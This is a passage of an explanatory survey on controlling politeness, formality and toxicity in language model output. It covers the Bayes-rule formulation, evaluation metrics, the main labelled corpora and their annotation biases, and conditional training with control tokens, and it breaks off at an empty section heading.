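# Controlling politeness, formality and toxicity in language model output, and how well the control holds

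## What it means to condition text on an attribute

Controllable text generation is the task of making a language model write text with a chosen property while the text stays fluent and still fits its prompt. An attribute, in this field, is a property of how a text reads, as opposed to what it is about. An, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, give reading level, politeness and toxicity as examples. Suppose a colleague writes, "Can you send me the sales figures today?", and the figures will not be ready until Thursday. Four answers could carry that news:

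| | Formal | Informal |
|---|---|---|
| Polite | I apologise for the delay. The figures will be ready on Thursday, and I will send them to you at once. | so sorry! they'll be done thursday, will send them right over |
| Rude | The figures will be ready on Thursday, as the schedule you neglected to read makes clear. | thursday. learn to read a schedule |

Either rude answer would become plainly toxic with a remark about the colleague's intelligence.

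### Politeness, formality and toxicity

Politeness is the degree to which a text shows its reader respect or softens a demand on them. Linguists distinguish negative politeness, which makes an imposition look smaller (an apology, an indirect question), from positive politeness, which builds goodwill (thanks, a greeting, praise). Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues (2013) scored the politeness of several thousand online requests in *A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors*. Five raters placed each request on a slider from "very impolite" to "very polite", and the average, corrected for each rater's habits, became its score. A list of polite words could not reproduce these scores, because the position of a word also matters. On a scale where the average request scores 0, Wikipedia requests with "please" in mid-sentence ("Could you please say more")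 averaged 0.49, while requests that opened with "Please" averaged −0.30, presumably because the opening usually leads into a direct order.

Formality has no agreed definition, so in practice a formal sentence is one that readers judge to be formal. Some linguists tie formality to the situation, such as the social distance between writer and reader or how much knowledge they share; others look for slang and poor grammar. *An Empirical Analysis of Formality in Online Communication* (Pavlick and Tetreault, 2016) had raters score formality by instinct, from −3 (very informal) to 3 (very formal). The raters agreed well on emails and rather poorly on news.

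Most work on toxicity uses the definition behind Perspective API, a free scoring service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Under this definition, a toxic comment is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive people out of a discussion. The service scores comments from 0 to 1. Toxicity is broader than hate speech, which attacks people for protected characteristics. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) points out that the people who labelled the training data could mark a comment toxic for its rudeness alone or its likely effect alone. Labels can also be numbers, as in the Civil Comments collection, where a comment's toxicity is the fraction of annotators who marked it as toxic (*A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset*, 2023).

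Politeness, formality and toxicity overlap but are not the same. Pavlick and Tetreault begin with two sentences that make the same harsh point, "Those recommendations were unsolicited and undesirable" and "that's the stupidest suggestion EVER", but only the second is worded informally. A sentence can also be both informal and kind, such as "no worries, take all the time you need". Pavlick and Tetreault had people rewrite informal sentences to make them more formal. Of the 100 rewrites they examined, half changed capitalization and only 7% added any politeness.

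Polite text can also be toxic. *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning* (2025) gives the example "Someone of your background must find this task challenging", and *ToxiFrench* (2025) has a category, "deceptive benevolence", for hateful propositions in a courteous or reasonable form. Such cases are hard to reconcile with the idea that an attribute concerns only how something is said, because the offence lies in the proposition and gentler wording doesn't remove it.

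In ordinary writing the attributes still tend to occur together. Kang and Hovy (2019), in *Style is NOT a single variable*, ran style classifiers over a million tweets and found that impoliteness correlates with offence, and politeness with positive sentiment. They then had GPT-2, a small model from that year, write text in chosen combinations of styles. Raters gave polite and positive text 3.11 out of 5 for stylistic appropriateness, and polite but negative text 2.52. Requesting one attribute can therefore introduce others, and unusual combinations are harder to produce.

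### How a language model chooses words

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it takes the text so far and computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σᵤ exp(z(u))

Here z(v) is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the text so far is "Do you" and the vocabulary has only three tokens, "want", "wanna" and "prefer", with logits of 0.92, 0.41 and 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The system picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

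Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, which tends to make text repetitive. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. The usual refinements, reviewed in *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), are top-k sampling, which keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Temperature divides the logits before softmax. A temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "want" in the example from 0.50 to 0.66, while a temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even. Because sampling is random, the same prompt yields different texts on different runs, so control has to work on the whole distribution of possible texts.

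### The conditional formula

Let c be the context, meaning the prompt and anything else in the model's input, and let x be a complete text made of tokens x₁ to xₙ. Ordinary generation draws x from p(x | c), the probability of the text given the context, which is the product of the probabilities at each step:

p(x | c) = p(x₁ | c) · p(x₂ | c, x₁) · … · p(xₙ | c, x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

Controlled generation draws x from p(x | c, a), where a is the desired attribute value, such as "formal". *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines the task this way, adding the control condition to every term in the product of next-token probabilities.

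Bayes' rule connects the two distributions. The probability that the model writes x and that x has attribute a breaks down in two equivalent ways:

p(x, a | c) = p(x | c) · p(a | x, c) = p(a | c) · p(x | c, a)

Dividing by p(a | c) gives:

p(x | c, a) = p(x | c) · p(a | x, c) / p(a | c)

The denominator is the chance that an uncontrolled answer to c has the attribute anyway. It is the same for every x, so it only rescales the result, and the formula usually appears without it (∝ means "is proportional to"):

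p(x | c, a) ∝ p(x | c) · p(a | x, c)

The term p(x | c) comes from the base model, the language model before any control, and is higher for text that is fluent and suits the prompt. The term p(a | x, c) is the probability that a given text has the attribute, which an attribute classifier can estimate. A text is a likely output only if both terms are reasonably high. For example, a legal notice is formal but a very improbable reply to a question about sales figures, while "thursday" is a probable reply with little formality. The formula also cannot produce a text to which the base model gives zero probability.

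Filtering is the simplest application. *An Invariant Learning Characterization of Controlled Text Generation* (Zheng, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes a chatbot that generates several answers and keeps one that a classifier accepts as non-toxic. The rarer the attribute, the more answers the system has to generate. If 2% of a model's answers are formal, a perfect filter needs 50 attempts on average to find one. The paper also simplifies the attribute term to p(a | x), so that it depends on the text alone. This is convenient but ignores context, which matters because "Thursday." is curt as a reply to an anxious colleague and unremarkable on a form.

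The same rule works one token at a time:

p(xₜ | c, x₁ … xₜ₋₁, a) ∝ p(xₜ | c, x₁ … xₜ₋₁) · p(a | c, x₁ … xₜ)

Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, illustrate a single step for formality, with "want" and "prefer" among the candidates. With invented numbers, and the three-token vocabulary from before, the calculation goes like this:

| Next token | Base probability | Chance that the finished text is formal | Product | Controlled probability |
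|---|---|---|---|---|
| want | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.150 | 0.435 |
| wanna | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.043 |
| prefer | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.180 | 0.522 |

The products add up to 0.345, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The total is the chance of a formal text before the model has chosen the token. It is usually discarded, but *Reinforcement Learning with Token-level Feedback for Controllable Text Generation* (2024) keeps it to measure how much a single token changes that chance. Here "prefer" multiplies the chance of a formal text by 0.90 / 0.345, or about 2.6, and "want" multiplies it by about 0.87.

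The third column is the hard part because it refers to the finished text. Whether "I have to say, you are" opens a compliment or an insult depends on words the model has not generated yet. An exact value requires a sum over every possible continuation, weighted by its probability (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025, *TRACE Back from the Future*). With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 20 tokens still to come, there are about 10⁹⁴ continuations, so every practical method that follows the formula approximates this term.

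Many systems also have a control strength, a number that sets how hard they push the text towards the attribute. Yang and Klein note that they could add one by multiplying the classifier's logits by a constant, but they leave it out because the result would no longer follow from Bayes' rule.

### Continuing a text and rewriting one

The context c can be the start of a text, which the model continues in the desired style, or a complete sentence, which it rewrites in that style. The formula covers both tasks, but they need different data and tests.

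In continuation, the model is free to choose the content. For *REALTOXICITYPROMPTS*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) cut 100,000 web sentences in half and used the opening halves, about 12 tokens each, as prompts. A continuation only has to be fluent, fit the prompt and avoid toxicity, and a model may meet these requirements by changing the subject. Kang and Hovy had GPT-2 continue "Every natural text is" in several styles. The formal version invited queries from the reader, and the informal one called every text "a bit of a hack". Both show the requested style but share almost no content.

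For rewriting, the goal in *Content preserving text generation with attribute controls* (2018) is a sentence with the original's content but new attribute values, where "content" means whatever information the attributes do not capture. The standard data are pairs of sentences. Rao and Tetreault (2018), in *Dear Sir or Madam, May I Introduce the GYAFC Dataset*, collected 110,000 of them, such as "Gotta see both sides of the story" with the formal version "You have to consider both sides of the story". Their raters judged formality, fluency and preservation of meaning separately. Separate judgments are useful because a system can keep the meaning without changing the style by copying its input, or produce formal text that loses the meaning by giving the same formal sentence for every input. *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer* (2025) also uses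 a classifier to decide whether a rewrite is formal and a different measure for its meaning. Toxicity fits this task less well than formality does, because the toxic part of a sentence is often part of its meaning.

### Where the control signal enters

A control signal carries the desired attribute value to the model, and it can enter in five places. Developers can put it in the training text, for instance by starting each example with a control token, a reserved symbol that marks the example's attribute. The model then learns p(x | c, a) directly. They can adjust the next-token probabilities, as in the table above. They can use a datastore, a searchable collection of text contexts each paired with the token that followed it, to favour tokens that came next in text of the desired style. They can put instructions or examples in the prompt. Finally, they can add a steering vector, which is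 a direction in the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes between input and logits. Prompts and steering vectors usually don't use an explicit estimate of p(a | x, c), so only testing can show how close their output comes to the target distribution.

### Four measures of success

Control accuracy is the share of outputs that a judge finds to have the requested attribute. The judge may be a person, an attribute classifier or another large language model. The figure can mislead when one value of the attribute is harder to produce than another. In a toxicity test by An and colleagues, plain prompting was 50.25% accurate but produced toxic text in only 0.5% of the cases that called for it. Nearly all the correct outputs came from the half of the test that called for non-toxic text.

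Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, and researchers use low values as a rough sign of fluency. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σₜ log p(xₜ | c, x₁ … xₜ₋₁) )

If the scoring model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. The scoring model is often not the model that wrote the text. Unusual writing scores badly even when it is good. In Yang and Klein's test on couplets, Shakespeare's own lines had an average perplexity of 333.8, compared with 44.3 for GPT-2's.

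Accuracy and perplexity should be reported together, because a method can improve one by worsening the other. When An and colleagues controlled politeness in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, prompting reached 56.7% accuracy at a perplexity of 18.6. Their own method, which raises the logits of tokens typical of the wanted style, reached 77.2% at a perplexity of 25.9. *DLM-SWAI* (2026), which applies a related method to models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right, also reports a third measure, similarity to the source text.

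The other two measures are specific to toxicity, and both come from Gehman and colleagues, who sampled 25 continuations of each prompt and scored them with Perspective API. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among the continuations of a prompt, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more. A small example has three prompts with four continuations each:

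| Prompt | Toxicity of the four continuations | Highest | Any at 0.5 or more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05, 0.10, 0.62, 0.20 | 0.62 | yes |
| B | 0.02, 0.08, 0.04, 0.11 | 0.11 | no |
| C | 0.30, 0.45, 0.15, 0.91 | 0.91 | yes |

Expected maximum toxicity is (0.62 + 0.11 + 0.91) / 3, or about 0.55, and toxicity probability is 2/3, or about 0.67, although only two of the twelve continuations are toxic and the average score is 0.25. Both measures describe a model's worst output over repeated tries, which suits a product that answers the same kind of prompt many times a day. For GPT-2 with non-toxic prompts, Gehman and colleagues found an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 0.48. With toxic prompts, these rose to 0.75 and 0.88.

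Both numbers also increase with the number of continuations. If each continuation independently has a 3% chance of scoring at least 0.5, the toxicity probability is 26% with 10 continuations and 53% with 25, so results are comparable only when they use the same number of continuations. Results also depend on the scorer, and Perspective API will stay in service only until December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

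## The labelled corpora for politeness, formality and toxicity

Most methods for controlling these attributes depend on a corpus of labelled texts. Developers train models on the labels, and they often train the attribute classifiers that judge the output on the same texts. The main corpora for politeness are the Stanford Politeness Corpus and a collection of emails from the American company Enron. For formality they are GYAFC, which is in English, and XFORMAL, which covers three other languages. For toxicity they are Civil Comments and RealToxicityPrompts. These invented examples follow the form of each corpus:

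| Corpus | Label | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford Politeness Corpus | polite | Thanks for fixing the first table. Could you also look at the second? |
| | impolite | You removed my link again. Why did you do that? |
| Enron emails | polite | could you please send me the figures by friday ? |
| | non-polite | send me the figures by friday |
| GYAFC | informal | hes prob just busy, dont stress!! |
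| | formal | He is probably busy, so you should not worry. |
| XFORMAL (French) | informal | t'inquiète, il va te rappeler !! |
| | formal | Ne t'inquiète pas, il te rappellera. (Do not worry, he will call you back.) |
| Civil Comments | not toxic | I think the council got this one right. |
| | toxic | Only an idiot would vote for this. |
| RealToxicityPrompts | non-toxic prompt | The mayor gave a long speech and |
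| | toxic prompt | Those idiots at the town hall |

### Politeness: requests between strangers and office email

Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues built the Stanford Politeness Corpus in 2013 from requests on Wikipedia and Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites. Wikipedia editors write to one another on talk pages, often to ask for a change to an article, and Stack Exchange users comment on posts to ask for details or propose edits. The researchers collected about 409,000 requests and paid people to rate 10,957 of them for politeness, 4,353 from Wikipedia and 6,604 from Stack Exchange. Each rated request has exactly two sentences, the second of which is the request itself and ends in a question mark.

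The raters were US residents on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. They rated how polite each request was, imagining that a co-worker had emailed it to them. The scores therefore reflect American norms for workplace email, even when the request came from a Wikipedia dispute.

To correct for each rater's habits, the researchers converted each rating r to a z-score, using that rater's mean m and standard deviation s (a measure of how widely the ratings spread):

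z = (r − m) / s

Suppose the slider runs from 0 to 100 and two people give a request 80. The z-score is 1.0 for a rater with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 20, but 0.5 for a rater with a mean of 75 and a standard deviation of 10. A request's politeness is the average of its five z-scores. The average request scores 0, but it might still be quite polite by other standards.

For experiments that needed categories, the researchers labelled the quarter of requests with the highest scores polite and the quarter with the lowest scores impolite, and left out the middle half. On Wikipedia, all five raters put the request on the same side of the slider for 62% of requests in the bottom quarter and 51% in the top quarter, but for only 8% and 3% in the two middle quarters. A classifier trained on these categories learns only from the clearer cases, although many ordinary requests fall in between.

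The researchers also measured which linguistic strategies go with high and low scores. These are some of their figures for Wikipedia, with invented examples. In a random sample of requests, 25% would be in the top quarter.

| Strategy | Example | Average score | Share in top quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | I really appreciate your help. | 0.87 | 78% |
| Deference | Great work on the new section. | 0.78 | 70% |
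| "By the way" | By the way, where is this from? | 0.63 | 58% |
| "Could" or "would" | Could you check the date? | 0.47 | 52% |
| Apology | Sorry to trouble you with this. | 0.36 | 53% |
| "Can" or "will" | Can you check the date? | 0.09 | 27% |
| Direct question | Where is this from? | −0.27 | 15% |
| Opening with "you" | You changed the date. | −0.30 | 17% |
| Appeal to fact | In fact, you did change it. | −0.38 | 13% |
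| Direct opening | So can you check it or not? | −0.43 | 9% |

Little in the lower rows is insulting. The study's example of a direct question is "What is your native language?" Much of what a model learns as "impolite" from this corpus will therefore be bluntness. Research on newer models still refers to the markers. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025), for example, cites them among the linguistic evidence on politeness.

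Eleven thousand requests are few for training a text generator. In *Politeness Transfer*, Madaan, Setlur and colleagues (2020) produced a much larger set by labelling sentences with a classifier. They took the emails of Enron employees, removed duplicates and unusable lines, and kept 1.39 million sentences in lower case. They scored each sentence with a politeness classifier from Niu and Bansal's earlier work with the Stanford corpus, then sorted the sentences into ten equal score bands. They treated everything above 90% as polite, which gave them more than 270,000 training sentences. People took part only in choosing the test set of 800 sentences that ask the reader to do something.

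Madaan and colleagues contrast polite sentences with "non-polite" ones, which they define as neither polite nor impolite, such as "Send me the data". They left out rude sentences because a word list can usually neutralize the insults. A model trained on this data learns to add courtesy to neutral requests but sees few examples of how to soften an angry one. It also learns the classifier's mistakes, since no person checked the training labels. Madaan and colleagues limit politeness to formal North American English. They note that "please" between close friends is normal in North America but can sound awkward or even rude in Arab culture.

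### Formality: informal answers and their rewrites

Rao and Tetreault took the text of GYAFC (Grammarly's Yahoo Answers Formality Corpus) from Yahoo Answers, a public question-and-answer site. They removed questions, sentences with web addresses, and sentences shorter than 5 words or longer than 25. They then scored the remaining 40 million sentences with a formality classifier trained on about 5,000 sentences from Pavlick and Tetreault's rating study. The corpus uses only the two topics with the most informal sentences, Entertainment & Music and Family & Relationships.

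The researchers drew about 53,000 informal sentences per topic for training and asked Mechanical Turk workers to write a formal version of each. Four experts reviewed the rewrites and rejected poor ones. For the tuning and test sets, 85 workers with a perfect record on the task wrote four formal versions of each sentence, because a sentence usually has several good rewrites. These workers also turned some of the formal versions back into informal ones, so that the corpus could test rewriting in both directions.

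A classifier chose the informal sentences in GYAFC, and whatever the workers wrote counts as formal, so no one voted on either label. When Rao and Tetreault scored both sides with an improved classifier, the informal side averaged −1.06 and the formal side 0.12. On this scale 0 is neutral and 3 is very formal, so the typical "formal" sentence is roughly neutral. The classifier's scores correlated with human judgments at only 0.56, so this result is approximate, but it suggests that a model trained on GYAFC learns careful everyday English more than the style of a contract.

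Many of the changes are also mechanical. In a sample of 50 rewrites from each topic, 47% contained a paraphrase, 46% changed capitalization, 40% changed punctuation and 12% expanded a contraction. A system can therefore make text somewhat more formal without choosing new words.

*Olá, Bonjour, Salve! XFORMAL* (Briakou, Lu and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to Brazilian Portuguese, French and Italian. The researchers selected 1,000 informal sentences per language from answers about family and relationships in the same Yahoo collection. Workers in Brazil, France, Canada and Italy wrote four formal versions of each sentence without changing its meaning. The workers first had to pass a formality test, and a native speaker reviewed their trial work. The researchers later removed rewrites that only normalized the text.

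Paraphrase is more common in these languages than in English. Native speakers found it in 74% of the Portuguese rewrites they checked, 75% of the French and 58% of the Italian. Formal rewrites do not always use formal address. In an Italian example from the paper, "in bocca al lupo!" (good luck!) becomes "Ti rivolgo un sincero augurio!" (I send you a sincere wish!), which keeps the familiar pronoun "ti".

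XFORMAL is a test set, so developers need training data from elsewhere. Briakou and colleagues trained several systems on a machine translation of GYAFC and found that neural models did about as well as a short list of hand-written rules, such as fixing capital letters and removing repeated punctuation. The translated training data may partly explain this result, but the result is also consistent with many rewrites being mechanical.

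GYAFC is still a standard test. *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer* uses GYAFC's test sentences, takes its examples of the target style from the training sentences, and measures success with a classifier trained on GYAFC. Every stage of such a setup therefore depends on how one group of paid rewriters writes formally.

### Toxicity: comments on the news

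Civil Comments, a commenting tool for news websites, published its archive when it closed in 2017. The archive holds comments from about 50 English-language sites between 2015 and 2017, according to TensorFlow, a machine learning library that distributes the data. Jigsaw then paid for labels and used the labelled data in a 2019 competition on unintended bias in toxicity classifiers. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) describes the labelling. The training set has about 1.8 million comments, and the validation and test sets have 97,320 each.

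Raters read a comment and chose "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic". The comment's score is the fraction of its raters who chose "Very Toxic" or "Toxic". Other questions produced scores for six subtypes: severe toxicity, obscenity, threats, insults, attacks on identity and sexually explicit content. For about 450,000 comments, raters also marked which groups the comment referred to, answering questions such as "What genders are referenced in the comment?" from a fixed list. Raters could mark "same-sex marriage" as a reference to gay people, which a keyword search might miss. These comments are not a random sample, because Jigsaw selected some of them with a model so that raters would see identity references often.

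Almost 9,000 people took part, according to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*. Sources differ on how many rated each comment. Xenos, Pavlopoulos and Androutsopoulos (2021), in *Context Sensitivity Estimation in Toxicity Detection*, report ten. Yue (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, reports that 66% of comments have four raters and that some have many more. The sample record in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification* also has four, so four is probably typical.

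Raters saw each comment alone, even when it was a reply. "Keep the hell out" looks hostile on its own, for example, but the previous comment had asked for the title of a film. To measure the effect of the missing context, Xenos and colleagues had five new raters score each of 10,000 of these comments alongside the comment it answered. The toxicity score fell for 24.2% of comments, rose for 9.6% and stayed the same for the rest.

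Some of the scores had to change because four raters can produce a score of 0.25 or 0.5 and five can produce 0.2 or 0.4, so the two groups can agree exactly only on 0 and 1. But scores fell more than twice as often as they rose, which sampling noise alone would not obviously cause. When the researchers reduced the scores to toxic or not toxic, 94.7% of the labels stayed the same. The 5.3% that changed is still sizeable for a corpus in which only 8% of comments are toxic.

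### What a threshold does to the votes

Many classifiers and control methods need a yes-or-no label. The competition used a threshold of 0.5: if k of a comment's n raters call it toxic, the label is "toxic" when k/n ≥ 0.5. With four raters, the rule works like this:

| Invented comment | Toxic votes | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The library should stay open on Sundays. | 0 of 4 | 0.00 | not toxic |
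| Did you even read the article? | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | not toxic |
| People who drive these trucks have no brains. | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | toxic |
| You're an idiot and so is your mayor. | 4 of 4 | 1.00 | toxic |

The first two comments get the same label, although one rater objected to the second. The last two also share a label, although half the raters did not call the comment about trucks toxic. The two middle rows differ by a single vote. "Hard to Say" has the same effect on the score as "Not Toxic", so the label also does not distinguish a rater who was unsure from one who saw no problem.

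Small groups of raters make labels near the threshold unstable. Suppose that 40% of all possible raters would call some comment toxic, and that four of them, chosen at random, vote on it. The comment gets the toxic label if at least two vote that way:

P(label is toxic) = 1 − 0.6⁴ − 4 · 0.4 · 0.6³ ≈ 0.52

So the comment is slightly more likely than not to be labelled toxic, even though most people would not call it toxic. With ten raters the probability falls to 0.37. If the rule required more than half of the votes, so that a tie did not count as toxic, the probability with four raters would be 0.18.

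Raters often disagree about toxicity. *Designing toxic content classification for a diversity of perspectives*, which used different comments and a finer scale, found some form of disagreement on 85% of comments. Developers can avoid the threshold by training on the vote share itself. Xenos and colleagues cite earlier work in which this led to better toxicity detection than training on majority labels. But a share of 0.5 doesn't show who disagreed, or whether the cause was two careless raters or a real difference between groups of readers.

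### RealToxicityPrompts

Civil Comments supplies training data, while RealToxicityPrompts is used mainly for testing. Gehman and colleagues drew its sentences from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages linked from Reddit. Because a random sample would have contained few toxic sentences, they scored sentences with Perspective API and took 25,000 from each of four bands (0 to 0.25, 0.25 to 0.5, 0.5 to 0.75, and 0.75 to 1). They then split each sentence in half and scored the halves separately. The labels are therefore one classifier's estimates, and no human raters scored the individual prompts.

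About half of the full sentences score at least 0.5 by design, but only about 22,000 of the opening halves do. In "The mayor gave a long speech and everyone who clapped is an idiot", the insult comes after the cut, so the prompt counts as non-toxic. The two halves' scores are slightly negatively correlated (−0.08), which suggests that the toxicity is usually in only one half. A non-toxic prompt may be the start of a toxic sentence, which makes the test harder than a set of harmless openings would be.

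For 1,225 of the prompts, all five models that the researchers tested without controls produced at least one continuation with a toxicity score of 0.9 or more. Many of these prompts were toxic themselves, while others ended in an opening quotation mark or a phrase such as "full of". At least 10% came from unreliable news sources or from Reddit communities that the site had banned or quarantined. Because of how the researchers chose the sentences, average results on the full set can't show how often a model would produce toxic text in ordinary use.

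### What else the labels teach

A model trained on a labelled corpus learns anything in the text that helps predict the next word or the label, including features that have little to do with politeness, formality or toxicity.

Topic is the most obvious case. In the Enron data, the frequent words in the most polite band are mostly courtesies, but those in the least polite band are mostly content words. A model that compares the two can score office business as less polite. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues used their classifier to score requests from different programming communities on Stack Exchange. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average was 0.59 for Ruby and 0.47 for Python, so the name of a programming language is weak evidence of politeness in this data. GYAFC largely avoids this problem because the two sentences in a pair have the same topic. But the pairs are all about entertainment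 or relationships, so they give a model almost no examples of formal writing about law or medicine.

The corpora also keep the conventions of each site. Every rated request in the Stanford corpus ends in a question mark, and all Enron sentences are in lower case. In *Nearest Neighbor Language Models for Stylistic Controllable Generation*, Trotta, Flek and Welch (2022) adapted the Stanford corpus, GYAFC and Civil Comments for a single control method. They used the politeness scores directly, assigned −1 to informal sentences and 1 to formal ones, and kept only the general toxicity label from Civil Comments. They also replaced code, usernames and web addresses with placeholders, which removes some of the most recognizable traces of each site.

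Much site-specific language remained. Before any style input was added, further training on the politeness corpus lowered a model's perplexity on that corpus from 218 to 126. The model had no politeness scores to learn from, so the improvement must have come from the general language of the two sites. A drop in perplexity after training on a style corpus is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned the style.

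Politeness labels can also reflect the writer's social role. On Stack Exchange, people who asked a question wrote more politely in the comments than those who answered (0.65 against 0.52 by the classifier's estimate). On Wikipedia, editors became less polite after they were elected as administrators. A model asked for polite text may therefore also write like someone who needs a favour.

Dialect is a more serious problem for toxicity. Gehman and colleagues review evidence that toxicity detectors overestimate the toxicity of African American English, partly because they rely on individual words. RealToxicityPrompts was scored by such a detector, so harmless sentences in that dialect may have entered its higher toxicity bands. GYAFC's workers made text formal partly by correcting spelling and replacing casual phrases, so a model trained on it could learn to treat nonstandard English as informal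 regardless of the occasion.

Mentions of identity have the clearest numbers. Borkan and colleagues report these shares of toxic comments in Civil Comments:

| Comments | Share labelled toxic |
|---|---|
| All comments | 8.0% |
| Mention women | 13.7% |
| Mention men | 15.0% |
| Mention transgender people | 21.3% |
| Mention heterosexual people | 22.8% |
| Mention gay people | 28.4% |

If these rates held for the whole collection, mentions of gay people would be about 4.6 times as common in toxic comments as in the others. Many of the toxic comments attack the group, so the pattern could arise even if the raters were unbiased. But a model can learn the association without learning to recognize the attack. It could then make its text less toxic by not mentioning gay people.

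Classifiers do learn this association. Borkan and colleagues tested an early version of Perspective API on simple template sentences, comparing harmless ones that contained the word "homosexual" with toxic ones that did not. The toxic sentence scored higher only 43% of the time, which is worse than chance. In *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, Surana (2026) found the same problem in a classifier trained directly on Civil Comments with a threshold of 0.5. Its overall error rate was 5.35%. Compared with comments that mentioned no identity, the rate was 16.5 percentage points higher for comments that mentioned gay people and 16.7 points higher for those that mentioned Black people. These two groups had fewer than 150 test comments each, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but all eight groups in the test had higher error rates.

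Even the word "you" is somewhat associated with toxicity labels. Yue reports that individual raters flagged 6% of non-toxic comments without the word and 10% of those with four or more uses, and that language models used as labellers exaggerate the difference. Replies address someone more often than opening comments do, so a model could learn to associate conversation itself with toxicity.

Developers can add harmless examples to weaken such associations. For Perspective API, Jigsaw added non-toxic comments, most of them short, that contained the affected identity terms. In the template test, the figure for "homosexual" rose from 43% to 91%. On real comments, Borkan and colleagues found a clear improvement for short texts but much less change when they included longer ones.

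## Attribute labels given to the model during training

Conditional training adds attribute labels to a language model's training text. Developers label each stretch of text by hand, by rule or with an attribute classifier, and insert the label in front of it as a control token. They then train the model to predict the next token as usual. To get text with the attribute, they put the same label in front of the prompt.

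In this invented example, GOOD and BAD stand for two control tokens:

| Stage | What the model reads |
|---|---|
| Training line | GOOD The council met on Tuesday. BAD Only an idiot would have missed it. GOOD The next meeting is in May. |
| Prompt at use | GOOD The mayor gave a long speech and |

If a is the label that applies at position t, training maximizes this sum:

Σₜ log p(xₜ | a, x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

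Ordinary training maximizes the same sum without a. The finished model needs no classifier at use.

A model trained without labels also adapts its style, but it has to infer the style from the context. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, write such a model's prediction as an average over the possible labels:

p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) = Σₐ p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁, a) · p(a | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

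Suppose "idiot" comes next with probability 0.001 in a good sentence and 0.05 in a bad one. If the context suggests a 10% chance that the sentence is bad, the model gives "idiot" a probability of 0.0059. A few hostile sentences might raise that chance to 60%, which raises the probability of "idiot" to 0.030. With the label GOOD in its input, the model can keep the probability near 0.001 in both cases.

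### Translation tags and control codes

German has a polite word for "you", "Sie", and a familiar one, "du", and an English sentence often doesn't show which one the translation needs. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2016) ran a pilot study of control over such forms in *Controlling Politeness in Neural Machine Translation via Side Constraints*. Their labels came from rules based mainly on the pronouns and verbs in the German half of each training pair, so even a blunt order with "Sie" counts as polite.

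In 2021, Schioppa, Sokolov and colleagues, in *Controlling Machine Translation for Multiple Attributes with Additive Interventions*, used these rules to label a standard set of training data. Only 7.9% of the German sentences were polite and 1.2% informal, and the rest got the label "unknown". The researchers then translated film subtitles and used the same rules to check how often the German had the requested form:

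| Model | Polite form | Informal form |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 62.7% | 8.5% |
| Tags | 85–88% | 78–83% |
| Added vectors | 78% | 70–71% |

The tags worked well even though informal sentences were rare in training. The ranges for tags come from models that also had tags for length and word order, arranged in different sequences. The order of the tags also affected translation quality, with scores ranging from 26.6 to 27.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. Tags also force continuous attributes into a few categories, such as five bands of length.

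The added vectors in the last row avoid both problems. The model learns a vector Vₐ for each attribute, and the system adds a weighted sum of these vectors to every encoded input token zₜ:

z̃ₜ = zₜ + Σₐ wₐVₐ

The order of the attributes does not affect a sum, and each weight wₐ can take any value. The vectors were at first less accurate than tags for politeness, but increasing the weight for the informal form raised its share to about 80%.

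When the researchers requested the "unknown" label, the model often switched to "man", the German equivalent of "one", so that "What would you like to eat?" became "Was will man essen?" They had meant the label for sentences that the rules couldn't classify, but most such sentences do not address anyone directly, so the model learned to avoid direct address.

*CTRL* (2019) applied conditional training to general text. The model had 1.6 billion parameters and about 50 labels, called control codes. These came from the structure of the data, such as the site a text was from, so nobody had to judge the text's style. *BOLD* (2021), a study of bias in generated text, traces the Wikipedia code to English Wikipedia and the Opinion and Thought codes to two Reddit communities. A code for reviews could also take a high or low rating, which gave some control over sentiment. But a code based on a source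 selects everything typical of that source, including its topics. A developer who wanted polite text would have to find a source with polite writers and accept its topics as well.

### Reward levels and numerical values

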